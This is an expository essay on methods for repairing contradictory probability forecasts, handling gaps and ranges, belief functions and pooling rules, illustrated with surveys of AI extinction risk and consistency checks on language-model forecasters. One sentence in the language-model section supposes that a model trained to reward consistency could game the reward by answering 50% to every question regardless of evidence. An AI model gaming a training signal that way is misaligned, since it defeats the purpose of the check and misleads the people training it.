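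Holding P(c) fixed avoids this. If Ben's P(c) stays at 10%, his 20% for P(U|c) gives a joint probability of 2% for "U and c". Least squares then raises P(U) and lowers the joint probability until both are 1.5%. His P(U|c) falls to 15%, and his P(U|not-c) becomes zero.

But the result depends on which numbers the researcher puts into the formula. If it measures the changes in P(U) and P(U|c) directly, without converting to a joint probability, P(U) rises to 1.99% and P(U|c) falls only to 19.9%. P(U|c) moves less because this version counts a ten-point change in it as ten points, while the joint-probability version counts the same change as one point. Neither version accounts for how sure Ben was of each number. A researcher who had asked him could give the surer answers more weight in the sum.

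### What to do about Ben

The table shows several ways of making Ben's answers coherent. The last column gives the value of information (VOI) of learning whether c happened, as a share of the maximum.

| Repair | P(U) | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not-c) | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, with P(c) fixed | 1.5% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 46% |
| Raise only P(U) | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 49% |
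| Lower only P(c) | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 55% |
| Lower only P(U\|c) | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 42% |
| Ask for P(U\|not-c), then recalculate P(U) | 2.45% | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 32% |

The first four repairs all imply that a catastrophe is impossible unless c happens, which Ben probably doesn't believe. Each repair stops as soon as it reaches the lower limit on P(U), where c accounts for the entire risk.

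The zero also distorts the results. In the conditional-tree study, the question that scored highest among the superforecasters averaged 6.34% of the maximum. Suppose Ben belonged to a group of eight in which the other seven averaged 0.5% on some question. With the least-squares repair, his 46% would raise the group's average to 6.2%. A question that scored low for the others would then look like one of the best in the study because of an answer that the researcher had partly made up.

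Asking Ben again is better, because only he knows what he meant. The researcher should show him the contradiction, for example "You said U has a 1% chance, but your other answers imply at least 2%", and let him change any of the numbers. A bare error message may encourage him to adjust whichever number gets him past the check fastest. Asking for P(U|not-c) also helps. If he says 0.5% and stands by his other two answers, his P(U) comes to 2.45%.

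Sometimes the researcher can't reach the forecaster and has to choose which number to change. P(U) is a reasonable choice if he gave it quickly at the start and then spent 20 minutes on the condition c. If he had held a P(U) of 1% for years and had never considered c before, lowering P(U|c) makes more sense. The researcher should settle on a rule before seeing how it affects the results.

Excluding Ben avoids inventing answers for him, but it can bias the results. The people who break the lower limit combine a low P(U) with a likely condition or a large update, so excluding them will tend to make conditions look less important than the people surveyed consider them. With samples of eight, one exclusion can change the ranking of the questions. Whichever method researchers choose, they should publish the original answers and say whether the conclusions hold with Ben's answers left unchanged,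 repaired and excluded.

Contradictions among all four numbers are usually easier to repair. In an earlier example, a forecaster gave Ana's three answers and also put P(U|not-c) at 9%, which implied a P(U) of 13.2% instead of the stated 10%. With P(c) fixed, least squares changes P(U) to 11.9%, P(U|c) to 29.6% and P(U|not-c) to 7.5%. None of these is zero, and a forecaster could plausibly accept them all.

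### Does coherence predict accuracy?

There is some evidence that repairing people's answers makes them more accurate. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested their program on five sets of forecasts. Rice University students had forecast share prices and economic indicators, basketball fans had forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners had forecast local house prices and pollution. Between 17 and 47 people contributed to each set, and each person judged ten simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "A and B" or "A or not-B".

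Removing each person's contradictions lowered the average Brier score, which is the mean squared error, by between 9% and 19%. The theorem guarantees that the score won't get worse, but not how much it will improve. A second measure is more informative because the theorem doesn't cover it. This is the average probability that people gave to events that happened, minus the average they gave to events that didn't. The difference grew in all five sets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for the share prices. But the forecasts were poor to begin with. Even after the repair, the average Brier scores were 0.273 for share prices and 0.257 for the Houston homeowners, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

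Other researchers have given people less weight in the group's average the farther their answers are from the nearest coherent set. In 2011, Guanchun Wang and colleagues applied this method to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election, and found that weighting made the combined forecasts more accurate. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average in two studies. They also repaired each person's answers before combining them, so weighting alone doesn't explain the improvements.

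Copying this method for forecasts of AI risk would be risky, because weights that depend on squared distance favour people who give small numbers. Ben's two probabilities differ by a factor of two, but a repair moves each by only half a percentage point. Somebody who put U at 40% and "U and c" at 45% would have made a much milder mistake, yet the squared distance would be 25 times as large. In a mixed group, the weighted average would shift towards the sceptics simply because their probabilities are low.

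It's also unclear what a contradiction reveals about a respondent. It may show that someone wasn't paying attention to an election survey, but in the conditional-tree survey it may show only that conditional forecasting is hard, even for superforecasters. Nobody can yet test which explanation fits forecasts of AI extinction, because there are no outcomes to score them against. Researchers could at least keep the first answers as well as the corrected ones, since everybody looks equally coherent after a successful prompt. They could then test whether those first answers predict accuracy on the questions with 2030 deadlines.

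### Consistency checks on language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, which makes them good subjects for this kind of test. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without instructions to reason step by step. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because FRI now publishes weekly conditional forecasts by language models on its dashboard.

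The researchers started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all of which had since resolved. From these they generated sets of logically related questions, asked each question separately, and checked the answers against ten consistency rules. One was the total-probability rule. Others required the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%, and P(c) times P(U|c) to equal the probability of both c and U.

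Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a and b are two probabilities that ought to be the same, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

V is zero when a and b are equal. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if V was 0.01 or more, roughly the score for giving one event both a 50% and a 60% chance. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half the negation checks. It also failed 41% of the conditional rule checks on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% on questions from news articles.

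This threshold is too lenient for small risks. Ben's 1% and 2% give V = 0.0017, so he would pass easily. V is stricter than squared error for small probabilities, but checking extinction forecasts would still require a much lower threshold, or a separate test of whether P(U) is above its lower limit.

The table shows the correlation between how much models contradicted themselves and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that models that contradicted themselves more tended to have worse scores.

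| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) × P(U\|c) = P(U and c) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total-probability rule | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy best on the platform questions and nearly best on the others, which is encouraging for anyone who collects conditional forecasts. The total-probability rule did badly, although its correlation on the platform questions rose to 0.77 when inconsistency was measured a second way, based on how much a forecast would vary by chance. The correlations cover ten rules, two sets of questions and two measures, all from a small group of forecasters, so some of the high ones are probably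 due to chance.

These correlations compare different models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also predicted forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, though the combined consistency score predicted it somewhat better. So the correlations don't show that making a model's forecasts more consistent will improve them.

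Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it several related questions, found the consistent set of answers that would earn the trader the most, and used the repaired answer to the original question. The model became more consistent on the rules they enforced, but it did not reliably become more consistent on the other rules or more accurate.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem is about the total penalty for all the answers and the program kept only one. A repair can lower the total while raising the penalty on a single answer. When the repair moves Ben's P(U) from 1% to 1.5% and U doesn't happen, his penalty on that question rises from 0.0001 to 0.000225, but his penalty for "U and c" falls by more.

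Rewarding consistency during training could be worse still, because a model could satisfy the negation and total-probability rules by answering 50% to every question, regardless of the evidence. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. They have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will let researchers test whether consistency predicts accuracy over years as well as months.

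## Working with ranges, gaps and refusals

In a spreadsheet, Chloe's missing P(U) looks the same as a question that a busy expert never saw. A researcher can safely ignore some gaps, but ignoring others will bias the group's average, so it helps to know why each answer is missing.

### Why people leave blanks

Some answers are missing because experts have limited time. The 11 experts in McCaslin and colleagues' main survey could choose to answer either six or three of its 13 questions, drawn at random. The published counts add up to 63 answers out of a possible 143. If everyone finished, ten experts must have chosen the six-question version and one the three-question version.

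Experts may also skip a question because it is outside their knowledge, as a virologist might with a question about computer chips. Others have a view but don't want to put a number on it. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were hesitant about their P(U) because they had thought a lot about extinction but much less about its exact probability.

Some people believe that the evidence doesn't justify any single number. The interviewee who would say only that the risk was between 0.1% and 50% may have thought this, or may just have been reluctant to commit. A follow-up question, such as "Do you have a best guess that you would rather not give?", could have shown which was true. The researchers left this person out of their chart of initial forecasts. Replacing the range with a number would have meant making one up, because different methods give very different results: the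 midpoint is 25% and the geometric mean is 2.2%.

### Random gaps and selective ones

Each expert saw a random subset of the questions, so the experts who answered a given question are a fair sample of the group, and the missing answers don't bias the averages. The averages are noisy, though, because a different handful of experts answered each question. A question may look informative only because the experts who were assigned it find every question informative.

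McCaslin and colleagues therefore also calculated standardised scores, or z-scores, for each question's share of the maximum value of information (VOI):

z = (a person's score for the question − that person's average score) / the standard deviation of that person's scores.

Someone who scores three questions at 1%, 2% and 3% gets the same z-scores as someone who scores them at 10%, 20% and 30%. Using z-scores changed the experts' ranking for 2050 to 2070. A question about high AI investment with little attention to safety fell from second place to fourth, and one about developers shutting down a power-seeking system rose from fourth to first.

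Standardising has its own problems when people answer few questions. A good question gets a negative z-score if the same person drew two better ones. With the usual formula for the standard deviation, a z-score also can't exceed (n − 1)/√n for a person who answers n questions. If an expert saw three questions and found one of them overwhelmingly important, its z-score could be no higher than 1.15. With six questions, the limit is 2.04. McCaslin and colleagues sensibly use the z-scores only as a check on their main results.

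Dropouts from long tournaments are harder to handle, because their reasons for leaving may be related to their forecasts. The concerned participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration put in far fewer hours than the sceptics, so worried experts may be more likely to leave a project that takes months. Suppose 50 worried experts forecasting 10% and 50 sceptics forecasting 1% start a tournament, but only 20 of the worried experts and 40 of the sceptics finish. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average falls from 5.5% to 4% and the median from 5.5% to 1%.

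The organisers can correct for this if they collected everyone's forecasts at the start. Counting each remaining expert 2.5 times and each remaining sceptic 1.25 times brings the average back to 5.5%. But this assumes that the people who left would have ended up with much the same forecasts as those on their side who stayed. If some experts left because the debates had persuaded them that the risk was small, the weighted average will not reflect that. Without any assumption about the 40 who left, the final average could be anywhere from 2.4%, if they would all have said 0%, to 42.4%, if they would all have said 100%.

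Gaps caused by specialisation or refusal are also selective. People often specialise in the dangers that worry them, so an average over specialists may be too high. Somebody who considers a risk negligible may not bother to estimate it, which also raises the average.

### What Chloe's two statements imply

A forecaster who refuses to give P(U) can still provide useful information. Chloe says c has a 40% chance and would at least double the risk, so her relative risk is between 2 and the cap of 2.5.

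They also limit the risk without c. If r is her relative risk, the total-probability rule gives

P(U|not-c) / P(U) = (1 − 0.4r) / 0.6.

This is one third when r is 2 and zero when r is 2.5. So Chloe is committed to thinking that the risk without c is at most a third of her overall risk, that the risk with c is at least six times the risk without it, and that at least 80% of the futures that end in U contain c. Her P(U) also can't be above 50%, because doubling it would then take P(U|c) above 100%.

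But these answers aren't enough to work out how informative c would be by FRI's measure, which also depends on P(U). If c exactly doubles the risk, learning whether it happened provides 6% of the maximum VOI when P(U) is 1%, and 11.5% when P(U) is 10%. A researcher who wants to rank questions by VOI still needs at least a rough P(U) from her.

### The tightest possible bounds

The same reasoning works for any number of partial answers. Chloe's possible futures are of four kinds, with these probabilities:

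- q₁: both c and U happen
- q₂: U happens without c
- q₃: c happens without U
- q₄: neither happens

The four numbers can't be negative and must add up to 1. Chloe's 40% means that q₁ + q₃ = 0.4. Her claim that c at least doubles the risk means that q₁/0.4 ≥ 2(q₁ + q₂), which simplifies to q₁ ≥ 4q₂. The highest P(U) she could hold is the largest value of q₁ + q₂ within these limits, which is 0.4 + 0.1, or 50%.

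De Finetti's fundamental theorem of probability says that if someone's stated probabilities are coherent, the values they could coherently give to any further event form an interval. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) traces the idea to de Finetti's Paris lectures, though he gave it that name only in his last textbook, and shows how to find the two ends of the interval with two linear programmes. A linear programme finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the limits are weighted sums too.

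The example in that paper has two events with known probabilities and a third that occurs if both or neither of them happen. Ana gives her warning events c and d a 20% chance each. The chance that both or neither happen could then be anything from 60%, if c and d never happen together, to 100%, if they always do.

The researcher can turn a ratio such as P(U|c)/P(U) into a weighted sum by dividing all four probabilities by P(U) and treating 1/P(U) as another unknown. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extend the theorem to allow ranges and rankings alongside exact probabilities. If Chloe adds that U is less likely than some natural disaster with a known 5% chance, this comparison caps P(U) at 5%, P(U|c) at 12.5% and P(U|not-c) at 1.7%.

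The same method can narrow a range. If the interviewee with the range from 0.1% to 50% had also said that some event was 20% likely and that the risk would be 10% if it happened, P(U) would have to be at least 2%. The top of the range would then be 25 times the bottom, instead of 500 times.

Some partial answers make the calculation harder. If Chloe gives c a chance of 30% to 50%, her claim about doubling involves P(c) multiplied by P(U), so the limits are no longer weighted sums. The researcher can handle this by trying many values of P(c) in turn. Her relative risk is then between 2 and 3.3, and the risk without c is at most 57% of the overall risk.

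The bounds also need to be read together. Chloe's relative risk could be 2.5, or her risk without c could be a third of her overall risk, but not both. Anyone who lists the extremes side by side in a report should mention this, or readers may combine them into a forecast that she could not hold.

### Combining people who skipped different questions

A simple average can be incoherent when people answer different questions, even if each person's forecasts are coherent. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with three people and two events, p and q.

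| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| q | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| p and q | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

The averages make "p and q" twice as likely as q, which is impossible. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor developed a method that lets experts choose which events to assess. It applies the coherent approximation principle to the whole panel at once, summing the squared changes only for the answers that people gave. An expert who skips an event influences it only through related events. If everyone answers everything coherently, the result is the ordinary average. The last column shows the result for the example, which implies that q never happens without p. None of the three said so,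 and repairing Ben's answers had the same side effect.

Predd and colleagues tested the faster version of the method on their five sets of forecasts, and its Brier scores were 3% to 14% lower than those of simple averages. Part of the gain came from repairing contradictions within individual people's forecasts, so it doesn't measure how well the method handles gaps. The researchers also assigned the events at random. Experts who choose which events to skip may leave gaps that aren't random, and the method can't correct for that. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* addresses a related problem, that some judges are more credible than others, by giving them different weights.

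Another weakness is that people who answer more questions have more influence. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew demonstrates this in *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60% and leaves out the third, which must be 20%. If he had included it, the method would have averaged the two forecasts to get 25%, 60% and 15%. Without it, the method returns 26.25%, 61.25% and 12.5%, which is closer to Amira's forecast. Dividing each person's total by the number of questions they answered reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

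Pettigrew instead replaces each person's answers with the set of all coherent ways to complete them, then finds the probabilities closest to everyone's sets. He measures the distance to a set by averaging the distances to its nearest and farthest members. Benito's answers have only one coherent completion, so the result is the same whether or not he writes down the last number.

The rule has a drawback when someone's answers leave more unspecified. Cleo says only that the first outcome has a 50% chance. The rule in effect fills in 25% for each of the other two, and combining her forecast with Amira's gives 40%, 42.5% and 17.5%. If the third outcome is a catastrophe, the group's estimate of its probability is 17.5%, although Amira said 10% and Cleo said nothing about it. The estimate also depends on how the researcher divides the possibilities. If the third outcome were split in two, the rule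 would fill in about 17% for Cleo's second outcome instead of 25%.

The least-squares method, which uses only what Cleo said, gives 38%, 56% and 6%. A researcher could also divide Cleo's remaining 50% in Amira's ratio of six to one, which makes the combined risk of catastrophe 8.6%. Dividing it this way seems reasonable if Cleo skipped the question for lack of time, but less reasonable if she refused because she rejects estimates like Amira's. With two people and one gap, the choice of method changes the estimated risk by a factor of nearly three, so researchers should publish the results with and without the missing values filled in.

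Filling gaps with the average also makes a group look more certain than it is. Suppose four of eight experts put P(U|c) at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, and the other four don't answer. The average is 20%, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved it) of 8.9 percentage points. Entering 20% for the missing answers leaves the average unchanged but cuts the standard error to 4.1 points without adding information. Statisticians usually avoid this by filling in each gap several times with different plausible values and including the variation between the results in the standard error.

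### When the range is the answer

The methods so far assume that everyone has a definite probability in mind, which the researcher tries to recover. But someone who thinks no single number is justified may offer a range as their whole opinion. The theory of imprecise probability represents this opinion as a set of probabilities, whose smallest and largest values are the lower and upper probabilities of U.

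These limits can be read as betting prices. If Chloe's range for U is 1% to 10%, she would pay up to 1 cent for a bet that returns $1 if U happens, and would sell the same bet for 10 cents or more. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) gives the formal definitions, in which an ordinary probability is the special case where the two prices are equal.

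De Finetti's theorem produces ranges, but *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) points out that his few remarks on ranges as opinions were mostly critical, though the theory of ranges he knew was still undeveloped. In practice, a range may not settle a decision. A regulator who would require a safeguard for any risk above 2% can't tell from "1% to 10%" whether to require it. The regulator could act on the worst case, but this gives the most influence to whoever states the widest range.

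### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a different way to report AI risk. He argues that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mainly from ignorance and only partly from randomness, and that a single probability mixes the two. He uses tools from a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book.

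Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from the sides you have seen, you get 1/3.

For AI risk, an expert would report three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that there will be a catastrophe (C), how certain they are that there won't be (N), and how ignorant they are (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The die's numbers, in the same order, are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

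The three numbers can distinguish experts whose probabilities look alike. By Lohn's formula, C/(C + N), an expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both have a probability of 25%. The first has strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the second knows almost nothing. However, the formula is a questionable way to convert the three numbers into a single probability. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which leaves the first at 25% but puts the second at 49.9%.

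Lohn combines two experts' reports by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. In his example, the experts give probabilities of 15% and 20%, and an analyst considers each of them 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's probabilities for and against the event by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, so the reports are [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

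| | B: catastrophe, 0.06 | B: none, 0.24 | B: ignorant, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe, 0.045** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: none, 0.255** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, none | 0.1785, none |
| **A: ignorant, 0.7** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, none | 0.4900, ignorant |

The cells for catastrophe add up to 0.076, those for no catastrophe to 0.408, and those for conflict to 0.026. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.026, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. The combined Belief in catastrophe is 7.8% and the Plausibility 58%. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to ignorance, which here gives nearly the same result, 7.6% and 59%.

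The combined result depends on what the experts meant by 15% and 20%. If they assign the remaining probability to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 4.2%. If they leave it unassigned because they don't know, the rule gives 32%. An analyst who has only the two probabilities can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason to ask Lohn's extra questions.

### Objections and replies

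The best-known objection to Dempster's rule, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, is that when experts strongly disagree, it can assign certainty to an outcome they all consider very unlikely. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that an AI catastrophe would take the form of a takeover and gives a pandemic 1%. Another is 99% certain of war and also gives a pandemic 1%. Because a pandemic is the only outcome both consider possible, Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% of the combined probability as conflict and gives a pandemic a probability of 100%.

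One reply is that the absurd answer comes from the experts' zeros. Each expert has ruled out the outcome the other thinks most likely, so if both are right, only a pandemic remains. If the analyst treats each expert as 90% reliable, the same rule gives takeover and war 47% each and a pandemic 1%. Yager's rule also avoids the absurd answer, by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, but its results can depend on the order in which an analyst combines three or more experts. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming.

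The assumption that experts are independent is probably a bigger problem for AI risk. Both rules treat each report as new evidence, but most people who study AI risk have read the same papers. Combining ten copies of [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] by Dempster's rule gives about [0.06, 0.89, 0.05], so repeating the same opinion ten times cuts ignorance from 70% to 5%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that leaves ten identical reports unchanged.

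High Plausibility is also easy to misread, because a scenario that nobody has studied has a Plausibility near 100% for lack of evidence against it. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but such numbers can't show which of many unstudied dangers to deal with first. Predd and colleagues suggest that experts express ignorance more simply, by giving probabilities where they can and abstaining elsewhere. This keeps the ordinary rules of probability, but an abstention doesn't show how much the expert knows.

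Sets of probabilities have their own difficulty, called dilation, in which learning the answer to a question widens a range whatever the answer is. Suppose an inspector tests an AI model and then tosses a fair coin in secret. The inspector reports the true result if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. Chloe puts the chance that the model is dangerous anywhere from 10% to 90%. Before the report, she gives heads exactly 50%. If the report says "dangerous", the coin landed heads only if the model really is dangerous, so her probability of heads becomes 10% to 90%. The same happens if the report says "safe".

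Critics find it absurd that Chloe knows in advance that the report will make her less certain about the coin. Defenders reply that the report links the coin to something she knows very little about, and that keeping the 50% would mean treating danger and safety as equally likely, which she has declined to do. She can also choose her bets about the coin before she hears the report.

Ranges are hard to score, too. If a researcher scores a range by whichever of its values turned out best, "0% to 100%" always gets a perfect score. If the researcher averages the squared errors at the two ends, a range with midpoint m and half-width h gets a penalty of

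(m − x)² + h²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting only the midpoint removes the h², so forecasters do best by hiding their uncertainty. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single number can strictly reward honest ranges in the way that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

Lohn answers that his method is meant mainly to help people think and communicate about risk, rather than to improve accuracy. He accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have more practice with probabilities. Researchers can ask for a best single number as well as a range or a three-part report, and score the single number on questions that resolve soon.

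## Combining the judgements of several people

Even when every forecaster has given a full, coherent set of answers, a researcher who wants one figure for the group has to choose a formula for combining them. The researcher also has to choose when to apply it, because combining people's answers to each question and then calculating a final result can give a very different figure from calculating each person's final result and then combining those.

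Two more invented forecasters, Xi and Yan, agree that U can't happen without c. Xi thinks c is 80% likely and puts P(U|c) at 10%, so Xi's P(U) is 8%. Yan thinks c is only 10% likely but puts P(U|c) at 50%, so Yan's P(U) is 5%. Averaging their answers to each question gives 45% for c and 30% for P(U|c), which multiply to 13.5%, well above what either of them believes. Averaging their P(U) estimates gives 6.5%.

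### The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median

The linear pool is a weighted average. If pᵢ is person i's probability and the weights wᵢ add up to 1,

**P = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.**

The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead. Writing L(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)),

**L(P) = Σ wᵢ L(pᵢ).**

With equal weights, the group's odds are the geometric mean of everyone's odds. For three or more outcomes, the researcher takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two if the number of people is even.

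Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The linear pool is 12.6%, the logarithmic pool 2.9% and the median 2%. If the most sceptical person switches to one in a million, the linear pool stays at 12.6% and the median at 2%, but the logarithmic pool drops to 0.7%. High forecasts largely determine the linear pool, while a single tiny forecast can sharply lower the logarithmic pool. The median ignores how far the extreme forecasts are from the rest, even when that distance is informative.

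The best rule depends on why people disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of the event is 5.5%, which is what the linear pool gives. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2%, and anyone who sold bets on the event at that price would expect to lose money.

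The logarithmic pool makes more sense when each person has evidence the others lack. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each expert gives almost 50% to each of the two beds they haven't checked. The linear pool puts the third bed at 50%, although between them the experts have practically ruled out the other two. The logarithmic pool puts it at about 95%.

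Disagreements about AI risk look more like the case of the two experts at 1% and 10%. FRI's concerned and sceptical participants exchanged arguments for eight weeks and their forecasts stayed far apart, so private evidence can't explain much of the gap. This favours the linear pool for anyone who has to act on a single figure.

### Overlapping evidence and extremizing

Averaging can also produce a forecast that isn't extreme enough. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Their combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones, but any average of their forecasts is 2/3 either way.

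Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from p₀, the probability that people would have given before seeing their own evidence:

**L(P) = L(p₀) + Σ wᵢ [L(pᵢ) − L(p₀)].**

The weights can now add up to more than 1. Each weight should be 1 if people's evidence is independent once we know whether the event happens. Separate tosses of an unfamiliar coin don't quite meet this condition, because they all depend on the coin's bias. Weights of 1 would give 80%, so we need weights of about 0.79 to get the correct answer of 75%.

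Extremizing has done well on short-term questions. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tried it on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common rules. According to Neyman, weights that added up to 2 worked well on real data, and the logarithmic pool has typically beaten the linear one. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, extremized its forecasts and gave more weight to accurate forecasters. Tetlock reported that the project beat a control group's combined forecast by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, though training and teamwork explain part of that. We can't infer from these results how the rules perform on small risks that are decades away.

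For such risks, the extremized forecast depends heavily on the starting probability, p₀. Suppose a group's logarithmic pool is 2% and the weights add up to 2. If p₀ is 50%, a common default, extremizing lowers the forecast to 0.04%. If p₀ is 0.1%, people's evidence has raised their forecasts, so extremizing raises the combined forecast further, to 29%. Since there is no agreed starting probability for extinction caused by AI, it seems best not to extremize these forecasts.

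Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied what a researcher can guarantee without knowing p₀. They compared each pooling rule with an ideal forecaster who has seen all the experts' evidence, and measured how much larger the rule's expected squared error could be in the worst case. Always answering 50% limits this loss to 0.25. With two experts, one of whom knows everything the other knows, simple averaging can lose 0.0625, while the best possible rule loses at most 0.0225. With a very large number of experts whose evidence is independent given the outcome, no rule can guarantee much better than always answering 50%. A thousand people who forecast 2% may all have started at 10% and revised down, or started at 0.1% and revised up, and a researcher who sees only their forecasts can't tell which. Real surveys are unlikely to be the worst case, but the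 result is a good reason not to rely on the size of the crowd.

More recent theoretical methods require additional information about the experts. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) combines experts' forecasts into a new forecast that is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In one example, there are three equally likely situations. The first expert says 30% in situations 1 and 2 and 70% in situation 3. The second says 10% in situation 1 and 60% in the other two. If both are calibrated, the true chances must be 10%, 50% and 70% respectively. No fixed weighted average of the two forecasts gives these figures, because the second expert is exactly right in situation 1 and the first in situation 3. But the calculation requires knowing how common each situation is and what each expert says in it. A hospital might have records of this for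 its doctors, but nobody has them for people who forecast extinction.

### Pooling the steps or the results

The table shows five ways of combining Xi's and Yan's forecasts. The two pools of full forecasts start from each person's probabilities for three outcomes: U happens, c happens without U, and c does not happen. These are 8%, 72% and 20% for Xi, and 5%, 5% and 90% for Yan.

| Method | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U) |
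|---|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Linear pool of full forecasts (the same P(U) as averaging final risks) | 45% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds for final risks only | – | – | 6.3% |
| Logarithmic pool of full forecasts | 37.4% | 25% | 9.3% |

Averaging each step separately gives too high a P(U) here because Xi gave a high P(c) and a low P(U|c), while Yan gave a low P(c) and a high P(U|c). In general, the average of people's products equals the product of their averages plus the covariance between their answers to the two questions. For Xi and Yan, the covariance is −7 percentage points. In a group where the people who expect c also think it very dangerous, averaging each step separately would give too low a P(U).

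The linear pool of full forecasts keeps the ordinary averages for P(c) and P(U), but its P(U|c) is 6.5/45, or 14.4%, less than half the average of the two conditional forecasts. Xi thought c eight times as likely as Yan did, so Xi's 10% gets eight times the weight of Yan's 50%. This is reasonable if one of them is right about the world, because if c happened, it would be evidence that Xi is the one who is right.

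By contrast, the logarithmic pool of full forecasts gives the same P(U|c), 25%, as the geometric mean of the two conditional odds, but its P(c) and P(U) differ from what we get by pooling those forecasts directly. A geometric mean lowers the probability of outcomes that people disagree about. Xi and Yan disagree strongly about "c without U" (72% and 5%) but little about U, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives some of the lost probability to U. The pooled risk therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the possibilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that a geometric pool is defined only for a chosen list of mutually exclusive outcomes.

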